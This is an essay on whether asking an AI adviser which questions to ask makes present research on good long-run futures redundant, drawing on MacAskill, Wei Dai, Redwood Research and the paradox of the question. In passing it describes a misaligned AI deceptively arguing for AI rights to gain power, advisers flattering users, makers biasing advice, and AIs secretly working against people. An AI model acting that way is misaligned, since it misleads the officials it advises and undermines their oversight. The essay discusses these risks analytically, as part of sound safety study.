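# Whether asking an AI adviser which questions to ask removes the need to set the agenda now

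## AI advisers and the case for postponing research on good futures

Millions of people already use AI systems as advisers, asking them how to act and what to think about politics. Will MacAskill, a moral philosopher at the research nonprofit Forethought, said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that AI systems will come to advise heads of state as well. If so, research on how to make the long-run future good could perhaps wait for those systems. One objection is that somebody will still have to know what to ask. One reply is that the adviser could supply the questions too.

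As of late 2026, AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Philosophy is closer to the work at issue. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates the models available at the time above most undergraduates and below doctoral students.

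Suppose that a few years from now a government must decide within months how the law should treat several million AI workers. Companies use them for bookkeeping, customer calls and drug design, and nobody knows whether they feel anything. The ministers can consult an AI system. The government is the *principal*, the person or body that an adviser serves and that makes the decisions, and the AI system that answers its requests is the *adviser*. The *agenda* is the set of questions that get the ministers' attention, in order of priority. Whether AI workers can suffer might be at the top, while nobody has thought to include whether they may own property. A minister could also ask the adviser the open-ended *meta-question*, "Which questions should I be asking you?"

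The ministers' options differ widely. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, describes the two extremes. In one, people own digital beings the way they own software today. In the other, digital beings own themselves, sell their labour and vote, and they soon hold nearly all the votes because they can multiply much faster than people. Intermediate schemes also have problems. MacAskill pointed out to 80,000 Hours that if AI workers kept half of the surplus they produced, their employers would have less to reinvest, and a country that granted such pay could fall behind one that did not. MacAskill said "I have no clue what that good society looks like" when asked about a society that people and trillions of AI beings could share decently.

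### Surviving and flourishing

The ministers' problem is one of many in a young field that studies how good the future will be if humanity survives. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes two ways of improving the long run. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, such as from extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, conveniently measured as a share of the best future that people could feasibly reach.

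If S is the probability of survival and F is the expected value of the future given survival, as a fraction of the best feasible future, then the expected value of the future is S × F, counting a future without survival as worth roughly nothing. Removing all risk to survival would add (1 − S) × F, and making every surviving future as good as possible would add S × (1 − F). MacAskill's illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are S = 0.8 and F = 0.1. On these figures, perfect survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while perfect flourishing would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all risk to survival. If S were 0.95 and F were 0.05, perfect flourishing would add 361 times as much as perfect survival.

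These ratios compare complete solutions, which nobody has. MacAskill thinks flourishing is probably harder to improve than survival, so he claims only that work on it is "in the same ballpark" of priority as work on survival. The ratios also depend heavily on the low value of F. Someone who thinks a surviving civilisation will mostly find its way to a very good future might put F at 0.9. With S still at 0.8, the order would then reverse, and achieving perfect survival would be worth more than twice as much as achieving perfect flourishing.

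Forethought's research agenda includes questions such as how plausible it is that a society gets nearly everything right but still gets the ethics of digital beings wrong, and whether very rich future people, once their selfish wants are satisfied, will act on ideology instead. Elsewhere in the same essay, MacAskill admits to having no good answers on how to divide the resources beyond the solar system, which are almost all the resources that anyone will ever use, or on the place of digital beings in society. MacAskill also thinks it would be a great mistake to commit today to one picture of the ideal future. The nearer aim is *viatopia*, MacAskill's term for a state of the world from which society can steer itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be.

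The field has so far produced more questions than answers, and few people work in it. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a career guide to this kind of big-picture work, guesses that only dozens of people do it full-time with a focus on AI.

### The redundancy argument

*Punting* a question means leaving it for later, better-equipped researchers or AI systems. The argument for punting most of this field's questions goes roughly as follows.

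1. Within some years, AI advisers will do this kind of research faster, more cheaply and better than people do it now.
2. Most of the decisions that the research is meant to inform will come after that.
3. The advisers will therefore cover the same ground again, and will finish before anybody needs the results.
4. So an extra year of research today changes few decisions, and the people doing it could do more good elsewhere.

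Rose Hadshar and two co-authors make a careful version of this case in *Which questions can't we punt?*, a memo for AI strategy researchers. They expect AI to expand humanity's capacity for strategic research so much that work added today could be worth orders of magnitude less, unless it helps before the expansion or speeds it up. They date the change to a month or two after research capacity reaches a hundred times today's level. Their "eyeballed guess" is that this will happen five years from the time of writing, with a range of about one and a half to fifteen years.

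A factor of a hundred is easy to underrate. At that rate a year of the whole field's present output takes less than four days. A philosopher who spends 2026 working out whether AI workers should own property will leave the ministers a paper that their adviser can improve on before lunch. (The sum assumes that the work splits into pieces that can run side by side. Some of it may not: Hadshar and colleagues allow that the question of how beings of vastly different scales can live together might need a lot of thinking in sequence, and so an early start.)

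Cost is another argument for postponing the research. Forethought's essay suggests that donors who pay human researchers today should later be willing to pay for "much cheaper and better" AI researchers.

The claim that AI advisers would do this research better needs defending, because much of the research is philosophy, where answers can seldom be checked. Bentham's Bulldog gives about 60% odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks it likely that such systems would get closer than people do even if they fell short. Part of the reasoning is an analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproduction and produced philosophical ability as a by-product. Engineers who aim at that ability directly should therefore manage at least as much. Philosophy also needs few physical experiments, so progress would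 not have to wait for laboratory work.

There are concrete proposals for training such a system. In one, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and each improved generation then grades the next. This relies on most people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. The researcher Carl Shulman proposes training several very capable systems to reason in different ways, seeing which does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and trusting that one on the rest. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that either approach could fail. Careful reasoning may only make a set of beliefs consistent, in which case a system that began from the wrong intuitions would still reach wrong conclusions. The redundancy argument can still hold even if the advisers have some of these flaws, because they need only do better, in the time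 available, than the few dozen people now doing this work, which is much easier than finding the moral truth.

The premise about timing is weaker, since some decisions must be made before capable advisers exist. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that leaving problems to aligned superintelligence is right in many cases and wrong in some. Hadshar and colleagues would still put a little effort into the questions they postpone, enough for a first-pass answer, in case they have misjudged what can wait. 80,000 Hours thinks it unwise to count on automating this research soon, because AI abilities arrive unevenly. A system could be superb at mathematics for years before anyone should trust it on the rights of AI workers. These are good reasons to keep some people doing this research, but the main claim still holds for any question whose answer nobody needs until capable advisers exist.

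### Why grant an aligned adviser

The argument also assumes that the adviser is *aligned*, meaning that it tries to help its principal and tells the truth as it sees it. The case of the AI workers shows how large this assumption is, because the ministers are asking an AI system how much power to give AI systems. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI could deceptively make moral arguments for AI rights in order to gain power. In the same conversation, he put the existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%, called that optimistic by current standards, and mentioned colleagues who say 70%.

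This section assumes, for the sake of argument, that alignment will succeed. If people cannot trust an AI adviser, they have an obvious reason to keep thinking without it, which settles the dispute about postponing research. The harder case is an adviser as capable and honest as anyone could wish. If people still have to work out the agenda for themselves in that case, they also have to do so with any worse adviser.

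### The claim that the questions last

Even if all of that is true, one could still answer the redundancy argument by saying that the lasting product of present research may be its questions. The adviser will redo the philosopher's paper on property rights, but only if a minister first raises the subject.

The *value of information* of a question, v, is how much better one should expect a decision to turn out if somebody answers the question first. Let p be the chance that the question reaches the ministers in time if nobody works on it now, and q the chance if somebody does. Because the adviser answers with almost no effort once a minister asks, work done now is worth (q − p) × v. If that work raises the chance from three in ten to eight in ten, it is worth half of v. This holds even if the 2026 paper got its own answer wrong, so long as nobody acts on the paper before the adviser corrects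 it. On this view, the work that keeps its value is *present agenda-setting*, which means finding and ranking, before capable advisers exist, the questions that matter for the long-run future.

The example of the AI workers shows why p might be low. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that most research on digital minds so far has gone into whether AI systems are conscious. He thinks this emphasis is a mistake, because people won't find out, and the pressing question is what to do while they don't know. Economic and political rights for AI systems have received almost no sustained attention. A government that inherited today's agenda would ask its adviser about suffering, get an excellent answer, and could then pass a law that settles ownership by default. It also might not think to ask whether the law should lapse after twenty years and force a fresh decision, the kind of arrangement Forethought's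 essay favours for AI rights.

Some history supports this claim. An 80,000 Hours guide credits Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who were looking for neglected issues of enormous scale, with pioneering the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and the AI company Anthropic now has AI welfare on its agenda. The guide also traces the field of wild animal welfare to researchers like the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. MacAskill sat in on the seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, found them "pie-in-the-sky", and now tells 80,000 Hours that they were enormously influential. But this is a list of successes, part of it from an organisation that is recruiting for the field, and it gives no estimate of p. Even without the early work, somebody would probably have asked whether machines had feelings once millions of people were chatting with machines that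 talk like people. The early work may have brought the question forward by a decade, or by only a year or two, which would be a much smaller achievement.

Hadshar and colleagues offer a different kind of support, suggesting that AI may be able to automate strategic research within a fixed set of concepts before it gets good at devising new ones. During that period, people who had supplied clearer concepts would be guiding a great deal of AI research, so their work would stay useful for longer than an ordinary finding. How much longer depends on the length of that period, which nobody knows.

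The most general version of the argument is economic. *As Answers Get Cheaper, Questions Grow Dearer*, a 2026 opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, compares AI with photography. The camera made accurate likenesses easy to produce, and painters such as Monet and Degas stopped competing with it and changed what a painting was for. On this account, abundant answers shift power towards whoever asks the better questions. The comparison depends on questions staying scarce, but the ministers can ask their adviser what they ought to be asking, which Monet could not ask a camera. If the adviser replies well, p rises towards q without anyone's help in 2026.

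## The proposal: ask the adviser which questions matter

Choosing what to investigate is part of research. Anyone who accepts that AI advisers will do better research on the long-run future than people should therefore expect them to choose better questions, unless choosing questions differs in some relevant way from the rest of research. The objector grants that the adviser will reason better than a philosopher about whether AI workers may own property, but assumes that it would never have raised the question of property by itself.

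Clients already rely on professionals in this way. Someone who inherits a house abroad can describe it to a lawyer and ask what they should worry about, without first listing questions about foreign tax law. A good lawyer will bring up a filing deadline the client had never heard of. The ministers could do the same with their adviser, which would also have an advantage over anyone compiling a list in 2026 because it could read the actual bill, the employment figures and the latest findings about the AI workers.

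### Wei Dai's version

In an online exchange in 2026, someone thinking of starting a grants programme on AI and philosophy asked Wei Dai, who has written for years about the philosophical problems of AI, how to spend $1 billion on AI labour during the most critical months of AI development. Dai would much rather see a long pause in that development but, as a fallback, suggested finding an AI that is highly competent at strategy and asking it "What questions should I be asking you", or what else to do with the money.

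The second half of that request, which is easy to overlook, leaves the adviser free to reply that the money would do more good elsewhere. If a minister asks only for questions, the adviser will supply them, even if the most useful advice would be to put off the vote.

Dai added that the request might have to change depending on how far the asker can trust different kinds of answers from the AI, and on how well the AI understands the asker's values, constraints and philosophical views. For example, a minister who trusted the adviser's economic forecasts but not its views on AI rights would want it to list the questions about rights without ranking them. An adviser that wrongly believed the minister cared only about growth would rank property rights by their effect on investment.

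Dai emphasized strategy because of a recent change of mind, having concluded that people are "really terrible at strategy" as well as at philosophy, and that good strategic advice might matter more than good philosophy in those months. Dai meant strategy at the highest level, deciding what to aim for, whereas AI companies will probably put more effort into strategy for completing concrete tasks. Dai's post *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) gives reasons why high-level strategy might be easier to train than philosophy. In both fields there is little feedback from reality and training depends on human judges, but people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is, and the skill is continuous with lower-level planning, which is easier to train.

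That argument is plausible, but no experiment supports it, and the two skills may be harder to separate than it implies. How high the suffering of AI workers should rank on the ministers' agenda depends on how bad that suffering would be, which is a philosophical question. An adviser that is excellent at strategy but poor at philosophy could therefore produce a persuasive list in the wrong order.

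### An adviser that maps the options

In a forum comment, Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI alignment, described a different kind of help. Thornley expects an aligned AI to be a *corrigible* assistant, meaning one that accepts correction from people, with no philosophical views of its own that it wants to act on. It could be very good at mapping the debate over a question. It would set out the possible views, explain why they are mutually exclusive (no two can both be true) and jointly exhaustive (one of them must be true), and add the most serious objections to each view, the replies, the objections to those replies, and so on. Thornley thinks this would speed up philosophy enormously, because human philosophers spend whole lifetimes filling in one small part of such a map, and make too many mistakes for their successors to rely even on that part.

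A map like this would often reveal questions that nobody had asked. Suppose a minister asks whether AI workers may own property. One branch might let each worker own property separately, and another might put it all in a common fund. The choice between them could depend on whether two copies of one program count as one worker or two, which is a new question for the agenda.

The principal still has to supply the question that the map starts from. A complete set of answers to "May AI workers own property?" does not include a clause that makes the whole law lapse after twenty years. It is also easy to write an exhaustive list that leaves out the details. "Full ownership, no ownership or some other arrangement" covers every case, but the arrangement the ministers need may be one that the list includes only as "some other arrangement".

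Dai objected to Thornley that the tree of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially, and that nobody knows how much of it has to be filled in before a problem is solved. If every claim draws five serious replies, eight rounds produce nearly half a million entries. At a minute each, reading them would take a minister about four years full-time, and the law is due within months. Somebody therefore has to choose which branches to follow. Dai doubts that AIs will necessarily have good judgement about this, and expects many people to give up on the tree and let the AIs draw the conclusions. Philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem still disagree about the answer, so even a good tree might leave the ministers divided.

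When Thornley tried using language models for formal philosophy, they were surprisingly poor at inventing proofs, following arguments and finding counterexamples. Models have since become so strong in mathematics that the complaint about proofs may be out of date. Thornley's tentative explanation, which could still matter, is that models learn from text containing little bad mathematics and a huge amount of bad philosophy.

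### The genie who knows what to wish for

The idea of letting the helper choose the request is older than today's AI systems. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device that can bring about almost any outcome its user can specify. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user tells the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user adds a rule against explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. More rules don't solve the problem, because any short wish leaves out most of what the user cares about. Yudkowsky concluded that a genie is safe only if it shares all of the wisher's standards, and that the wisher could simply tell such a genie, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for."

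The meta-question resembles that wish, except that the adviser only hands over a list. The ministers can read the list before anything happens, so a bad answer is much less dangerous than a bad wish. It is also harder to detect, because a question missing from a list is much less noticeable than an exploding building.

Yudkowsky went on to argue that "With a safe genie, wishing is superfluous", since a genie with the wisher's values needs no instructions. This seems to make the meta-question either unnecessary or unreliable. If the adviser shares the ministers' values completely, it could raise the right questions unprompted, and if it doesn't, it may answer an open request poorly. But an honest adviser may know part of what the ministers care about and learn more from their reaction to a first list. Unlike the genie, it gets a second chance, and the ministers lose only an afternoon if the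 first list is poor.

Yudkowsky's point in the essay is that human values are complicated, so an AI would have to want many things to share them. In a note added in 2024, he rejected the interpretation that a superintelligence would find human values very hard to understand or predict. An adviser could understand a minister's values well enough to write an excellent list of questions without sharing those values.

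### Asking, volunteering and deferring

The proposal can be weaker or stronger, depending on who acts first and who decides. Dai's answer about the $1 billion is the weakest form, in which the principal asks the adviser. The ministers stay in charge, but they get nothing if none of them asks.

In a stronger form of the proposal, the adviser raises issues without being asked. In 2024, Carl Shulman described to 80,000 Hours what trustworthy AI advisers could have told leaders at each stage of the COVID-19 pandemic. A president who wanted a vaccine before an election would have learned that the timetable was too slow, and that deliberately infecting volunteers in trials could bring the vaccine forward by months. The adviser would also have pointed out that committees went home for the weekend when they could have decided three days earlier, a delay few presidents would think to ask about.

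This example is much more convincing in hindsight, since everyone now knows where the delays were. The president also already has the right goal, and the adviser finds the obstacles to it. The ministers may need an adviser that tells them their bill has the wrong goal. Volunteering that is a bigger step for the adviser, and the ministers would find it harder to hear.

Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, asks for something closer to that. Goldhaber predicts that good advisers would warn people everywhere against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable AI systems, if it really is a danger. People would have to trust the advisers, the advisers would need reliable ways of finding the truth, and different advisers and their users would have to trust one another's reasoning. Goldhaber acknowledges that this might fail. For example,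 the advisers might flatter their users' existing beliefs, or their makers might have reasons to play down catastrophic risks. Shulman raised a similar worry about someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets a rule that suits OpenAI. If the adviser volunteers the questions, a biased maker can influence the choice of subject as well as the answer.

In the strongest form of the proposal, people hand over the strategic choices to the AIs. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* uses "deferring" to mean that AIs do virtually all the work of developing safer and more capable successors, manage external risks and make the strategic decisions. People could defer on only some tasks at first and keep others, including strategy, until later AIs are good enough. Under full deference, the AIs set their own agenda, so nobody has to ask them what to work on.

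This demands far more of the AIs than answering a minister does. They must not be secretly working against people, and they must do well on messy, conceptual work that people can't effectively check. Redwood Research suggests aiming for AIs that match top human experts and are possibly especially good at thinking of important considerations, which is close to the skill the meta-question requires. It guesses that AIs with a good enough start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead. It also says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be much better.

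Even this plan keeps humans in control of long-run choices that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. Research on good futures is meant to inform these choices. The AIs could deal with sabotage and dangerous rival systems by themselves, but the ministers would probably have to decide the legal status of AI workers, and they would again need to know what to ask.

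### How the request would work in practice

A minister would seldom ask once and stop. The procedure is better understood as a loop.

1. *Ask.* The minister describes the bill, the deadline, what the government cares about and what it can't do, and asks which questions deserve attention.
2. *Read.* The adviser returns a ranked list, with a note on how each answer could change the law. Property rights are on it, and so is a rule about copying.
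3. *Follow up.* The minister asks why copying ranks so high. The adviser explains that if each copy had a vote, one company could produce a majority overnight.
4. *Ask again.* The minister now sees that the bill affects elections as well as employment, tells the adviser so, and asks what the government should be asking in light of that.

The minister should stop when the expected improvement to the law is too small to justify another round. The loop is attractive because the minister can start with a clumsy request and use each answer to write a better one.

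Suppose each round finds half of the important questions still missing. After five rounds, only 1/32 of them, about 3%, would remain. This assumes that every question has the same chance of coming up in each round. If a fifth of the questions are ones that neither the minister nor the adviser would ever think of, the missing share can't fall below 20%, however often the minister asks.

### What the reply has to assume

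Without the loop, present work on the agenda is worth (q − p) × v, where p is the chance that a question reaches the ministers without that work and q is the chance that it reaches them with it. Let s be the chance that the loop brings the ministers a question they would otherwise have missed, and assume s is the same whether or not anyone does the present work. Then p rises to p + (1 − p)s, q rises to q + (1 − q)s, and the value of present work falls to (1 − s) × (q − p) × v. If s is close to 1, the reply succeeds and there is almost no reason to work on the agenda now.

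For s to be that high, six things have to go right. If each had a 90% chance, given that the ones before it held, s would be about 53% and present work would keep nearly half its value. At 98% each, it would keep about 11%. The premises are:

1. The request has a useful answer. This sounds obvious, but a philosophers' puzzle about an angel who will answer a single question casts some doubt on it.
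2. Somebody makes the request and takes the answer seriously. Dai doubts that key decision makers would think to ask.
3. The adviser can find the important questions, including ones that nobody has given it.
4. The asker's limits do not spoil the answer. Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people would find it difficult to instruct a superintelligent AI sensibly, and treats this as a separate problem from whether it would want to obey.
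5. Somebody can notice when the list has a gap.
6. The answer comes while the ministers can still change the law.

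## Whether "what is the best question?" has a useful answer

Philosophers have a story in which asking "what is the best question?" fails completely, even though the adviser knows everything and has promised to tell the truth.

### The angel's reply

In *The Paradox of the Question* (Markosian 1997), an angel appears at a large conference of philosophers and offers to answer one question truthfully. Someone suggests asking whether to check a car's oil when the engine is hot or cold. Most of the philosophers want to learn something more important but don't know what to ask, so they consider letting the angel choose the question.

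They could ask what the best question is and what its answer is, but that would be two questions. If they asked only for the best question, they would have no chance to ask it, and if they asked only for its answer, they might hear "seven" and have no idea what it meant. With time running out, a young logician proposes asking for a single thing, the ordered pair of the best question they could ask and its answer. Nearly everyone is delighted, but the angel replies that the pair consists of the question they have just asked and the answer they are now hearing, and disappears.

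Markosian, who based the story on a joke, leaves the reader to work out what went wrong. Sider (1997) argues in *On the Paradox of the Question* that the angel's answer was false. He ranks questions by how much humanity would benefit from having them answered. If the angel's reply were correct, the logician's question would be the best anyone could ask. But the reply is useless, and even the question about car oil would do more good, so the logician's question can't be the best.

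An honest angel would also have struggled to answer the logician's request. In *The Paradox of the Question*, which shares its title with Markosian's article, Wasserman and Whitcomb (2011) derive a contradiction whether or not that request is the best question.

Suppose that M is the best question.

1. M has an answer, because a question without one would be a poor choice. Call the answer X.
2. M asks for the best question paired with its answer. The best question is M and its answer is X, so X = ⟨M, X⟩.
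3. X tells the philosophers nothing they can use.
4. The question about car oil would have helped them more, so M is not the best question.

Now suppose that some other question, Q, is the best, and that its answer is A.

1. Anyone who asks Q learns A.
2. Anyone who asks M hears ⟨Q, A⟩, and so learns A and also that Q was the best question to ask.
3. The extra knowledge is worth something (Wasserman and Whitcomb stipulate this), so M is a better question than Q.
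4. Q could have been any question except M, so only M can be the best.

If M is the best question, then it isn't, and if some other question is the best, then M is. In some versions of set theory, a pair can't contain itself, as X does, but this doesn't make M a better question, because a question with no answer is no more useful than one with a useless answer.

The argument assumes that exactly one question is best. Wasserman and Whitcomb drop that assumption, which makes M like a request for the largest whole number. An honest angel would apologise and explain that no such pair exists. The mathematician Mike Shulman, commenting on John Baez's blog post *The Ultimate Question, and its Answer* (2016), also thought the angel shouldn't be judged too harshly. Even an informative reply would have been false, because it would have made M a better question than the one the angel named.

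### One of the best questions

Sider changed the request to allow for ties. The new version, N, is for a pair made up of *one of* the best questions and one of its answers. Sider considers the resulting paradox the real one, and did not know how to resolve it.

Suppose that N is one of the best questions.

1. It can't be the only one, because its only answer would then be N paired with that same answer, which is useless. It must tie with ordinary questions, such as how to end world hunger.
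2. N therefore has several correct answers. Some of them include a solution to world hunger, but one is the useless pair.
3. Asking N carries a risk of getting the useless pair, and asking about world hunger doesn't. N is therefore worse than the questions it ties with, and is not one of the best.

Suppose instead that N is not one of the best questions.

1. No correct answer to N can then name N, so the risk disappears.
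2. Every correct answer gives one of the best questions along with its answer.
3. N is therefore as good as that question, which makes it one of the best.

One response is to deny that there are any best questions. Sider doubted that pure reasoning could force anyone to accept this, and added that if the angel allowed fifteen seconds for a question in English, there would be only finitely many to choose from. Wasserman and Whitcomb find the doubt puzzling, since Sider had just used pure reasoning to show that no single question is the best. But they don't answer his point about fifteen seconds, which is a good one, because if finitely many questions each have a fixed value, at least one has a value that no other exceeds.

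N has no fixed value because how good it is depends on which questions are best, and N is itself a candidate. Shulman compared this with Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest whole number not nameable in under eleven words". That phrase has ten words, so it seems to name a number that no phrase of its length can name. The trouble arises because the phrase is one of the names it refers to. This suggests a simple repair: keep the request out of its own ranking. A minister could ask for the best question "apart from requests like this one". The adviser could then rank the remaining questions and report the top one without contradiction.

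Wasserman and Whitcomb also offer a solution that still allows for best questions. They deny that N is riskier than other questions. Asked how to end world hunger, the angel could truthfully say that the solution to world hunger is the solution to world hunger. Sider had made the same observation in a footnote but didn't apply it to the paradox. If every question can get a useless reply, then N is no worse than the others, and the first half of Sider's argument fails.

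Clark (2012), in *Paradoxes from A to Z*, resolves the paradox by distinguishing a question's wording from a particular occasion of asking it. The same words might get a useless reply on Monday, which makes that question a bad one, and the solution to world poverty on Tuesday, which makes that question one of the best. If the angel replies on Monday that this question is one of the best, the reply is false, and no contradiction follows. On this view, nobody can judge the meta-question by its wording alone, because its value depends on who answers it and how.

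### Better requests, and what defeats them

More generally, a truthful answer need not be helpful. Wasserman and Whitcomb illustrate this by asking the angel who wrote *Huckleberry Finn*. The angel could truthfully answer "Mark Twain", "the author of *Huckleberry Finn*" or, if it likes Twain best, "my favourite author". If it has privately nicknamed Twain "Al", it could also answer "Al". Several philosophers have tried to word a request that would get a useful answer from such an angel.

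Sider proposed asking which truth would benefit people most if the angel told it to them. The angel then couldn't just answer "seven", because a statement too short to understand wouldn't be among the most beneficial. This also asks for the useful information directly, as the ministers could by asking their adviser what they most need to know. But the angel can describe the truth without stating it. In Baez's example, the angel says only that it is the truth they will all discover on a certain day in 2020, two days after it stops being useful. Sider had foreseen this kind of evasion and suggested asking for the truth under some standard name.

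Alexander Scott and Michael Scott thought in 1999 that Sider had asked for too little. According to Wasserman and Whitcomb, they proposed numbering every question that English can express and asking for the whole sequence of answers, with "rhubarb" wherever a number has no answerable question. This request fails because of the order of the answers: the angel might begin with infinitely many trivial truths, and nobody would live to hear an important one. Varzi (2001), in *The Best Question*, adds that people may need to learn some fact within a year to avoid accidentally blowing up the planet, and nothing guarantees that it comes early enough.

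Varzi's own request asks the angel to consider only sentences of at most n words from a fixed vocabulary, which makes the list finite. One truth should come before another if people would benefit more from learning it first. If the benefits can't be compared, the shorter truth goes first, and truths of equal length go in alphabetical order. Varzi then removes logical duplicates, pairs each truth with the question it answers, and ranks the questions by benefit too. This puts the useful material at the start, so if a diet of pasta puttanesca and kumquats prolonged life, the angel would mention it early and the listeners would live to hear more of the list. The length limit also keeps the request from appearing in the list together with its enormous answer.

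The list's usefulness depends almost entirely on its order, because only the beginning could matter to anyone alive. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows about 10^40 strings of ten words. If only one in a trillion trillion were a true sentence, 10^16 would remain, and the angel would need more than 300 million years to read them out at one a second.

An unhelpful angel can still evade Varzi's request by answering "the sequence I'm thinking of right now". Varzi replies that an angel should obey the ordinary rules of conversation, especially the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. But Varzi also imagines an angel who speaks more and more slowly and never finishes the first item, and one whose voice is so loud that it kills everyone. Varzi's last version asks what the sequence would sound like if Varzi read it aloud,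 and a sarcastic angel could reply that it would sound like a pedantic philosopher talking about important things.

### Making the truth depend on helping

Wasserman and Whitcomb look for a request to which any unhelpful reply would be false, so that an honest angel would have to help even if it weren't courteous.

Asking for "a helpful reply" to Varzi's question doesn't achieve this, because the angel could name such a reply "Claire" and then answer only "Claire". A better attempt asks the angel to name something such that telling people something about it would benefit them as much as telling them anything could.

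Suppose the angel tries the same trick and answers "Darrel". The angel is then claiming that telling people something about Darrel would benefit them as much as possible. But the angel has just told them something about Darrel, and they are no better off, so the claim is false and an honest angel can't make it. "The thing I'm thinking of" fails for the same reason. The device works because the angel, in replying, is already doing the telling that the reply describes.

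The angel could still reply, honestly but uselessly, that no such thing exists. This could be true if the possible benefits had no maximum, so that there was always something better than whatever the angel might say. Wasserman and Whitcomb therefore add a fallback, asking for something "very very beneficial" if nothing is maximally beneficial. But this bar may be set too low or too high. If the angel has something very, very, very beneficial to offer, the questioner may get something less beneficial instead. If it has only something very beneficial to offer, the answer is again that no such thing exists.

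Wasserman and Whitcomb use a sliding scale in their final request, which they say they would actually make. If there is no maximum, they ask for something beyond x "verys", where x is the factorial of the largest number that anyone has ever mentioned. If even that is unavailable, they ask for the highest level the angel can reach. Yet a larger x would slightly improve the request, and x can always be made larger, so the series of better requests never ends. They can't think of a comparable request outside this series, and they conclude that there seem to be no best questions, as their first way out of Sider's paradox had suggested.

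They are unsure what someone in this position should do. Perhaps every choice is wrong, because a better one was always available. Or perhaps any request far enough along the series is good enough.

The second view seems much more sensible, at least for the ministers. The series goes on forever only if an answer can bring unlimited benefit, but the value of information, v, can't exceed the improvement from the law they would pass in ignorance to the best law they could pass. If one question would capture 99% of that improvement and another would capture 98%, they lose very little by asking the second. Even if there were no best question, a request for several very good ones would still have an answer.

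### What carries over to a real adviser

Most of the angel's restrictions don't apply to the ministers. They can ask more than once, so they can use the plan the philosophers rejected, which was to find out what the best question is and ask it later. If the adviser replies that the best question is the one just asked, a minister can say "and apart from that?" Being able to follow up also means that no single request has to be perfect.

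The restrictions can return when people don't trust the adviser. *Contest*, a 2019 forum post, offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an *Oracle*, an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. The post considered two designs meant to prevent manipulation. A low-bandwidth Oracle must choose its answer from a relatively short list. A counterfactual Oracle gets a reward only when no person sees its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. In both designs, each run stands alone and long discussions to clarify terms are impossible. If the ministers wrote the list of questions, a low-bandwidth Oracle could pick the best one but could never suggest one they had missed. The meta-question is therefore most useful when people trust the adviser enough to have an open conversation with it.

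A cooperative adviser wouldn't answer "Darrel". In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Aaronson calls the angel's reply a "standard joke" about genies and superintelligent AIs, and a cabinet would soon replace an adviser that answered this way. The adviser is more likely to be unhelpful in duller ways. Asked for the most important question about AI workers, it could reply, "What law would be fairest to everyone it affects?" That may well be the most important question, but it gives the ministers nothing to act on. The adviser could also name a question that takes three years to study when the ministers must vote in three months. This is an ordinary version of Baez's reply, without the trickery.

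The ministers could borrow Wasserman and Whitcomb's device and tell the adviser to mention a question only if hearing it now would lead them to a better law. An honest adviser would then have to leave out the grand question about fairness if it expected the ministers to ignore it. But unlike the angel, an adviser can only estimate what effect its words will have. To be helpful it would have to forecast well, and even a perfectly honest adviser could give the ministers a useless list if its estimate were wrong.

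Aaronson describes another way to rely less on goodwill. The genie in the post can answer only by pointing to evidence that any competent person can check once they know where to look, such as the location of the Ark of the Covenant. The ministers could check parts of an adviser's list in the same way. If the adviser says they should ask about copying because one company could create more voters than the country has now, they can check the arithmetic. But evidence alone wouldn't settle whether copying should rank above suffering, because that also depends on what the ministers care about.

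### Benefit to whom?

All the improved requests rely on the word "beneficial", and none defines it. Sider has the whole human race in mind. Varzi includes later generations and assumes that the truths can be ordered by benefit. This is enough for a paradox, because the contradiction appears under any reasonable measure of benefit. But the ministers need an actual list, so the measure matters a great deal to them.

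A minister who counts only the interests of present citizens might get a list of questions that starts with how the law will affect wages. If the interests of AI workers count too, the first question could be whether they suffer. For someone thinking about the next thousand years, the most important question may be whether the law should expire after twenty years. The adviser could honestly give any of these lists in response to the same request, depending on which standard it assumed. If it didn't mention that assumption, the minister might mistake a moral choice for a fact about which questions matter.

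The ordering leaves a lot out. When two truths can't be compared, Varzi's rule puts the shorter one first. Suppose nobody can say whether it would be better to learn first that AI workers suffer or that the law will cut wages by a tenth. "AI workers suffer" would then go first. If a minister reads only the first page, a rule like this could decide what the government discusses.

A government also has several members, and they may not share an ordering. Suppose three ministers rank the same questions as follows:

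| Minister | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Suffering | Ownership | Wages |
| Trade | Ownership | Wages | Suffering |
| Labour | Wages | Suffering | Ownership |

Two of the three ministers rank suffering above ownership, two rank ownership above wages, and two rank wages above suffering. The majority preference is circular, so the government has no best question, even though there are only three to choose from and each minister has a clear favourite. The adviser can't remove the circle by knowing more about AI workers. Somebody has to decide how the ministers' views should count.

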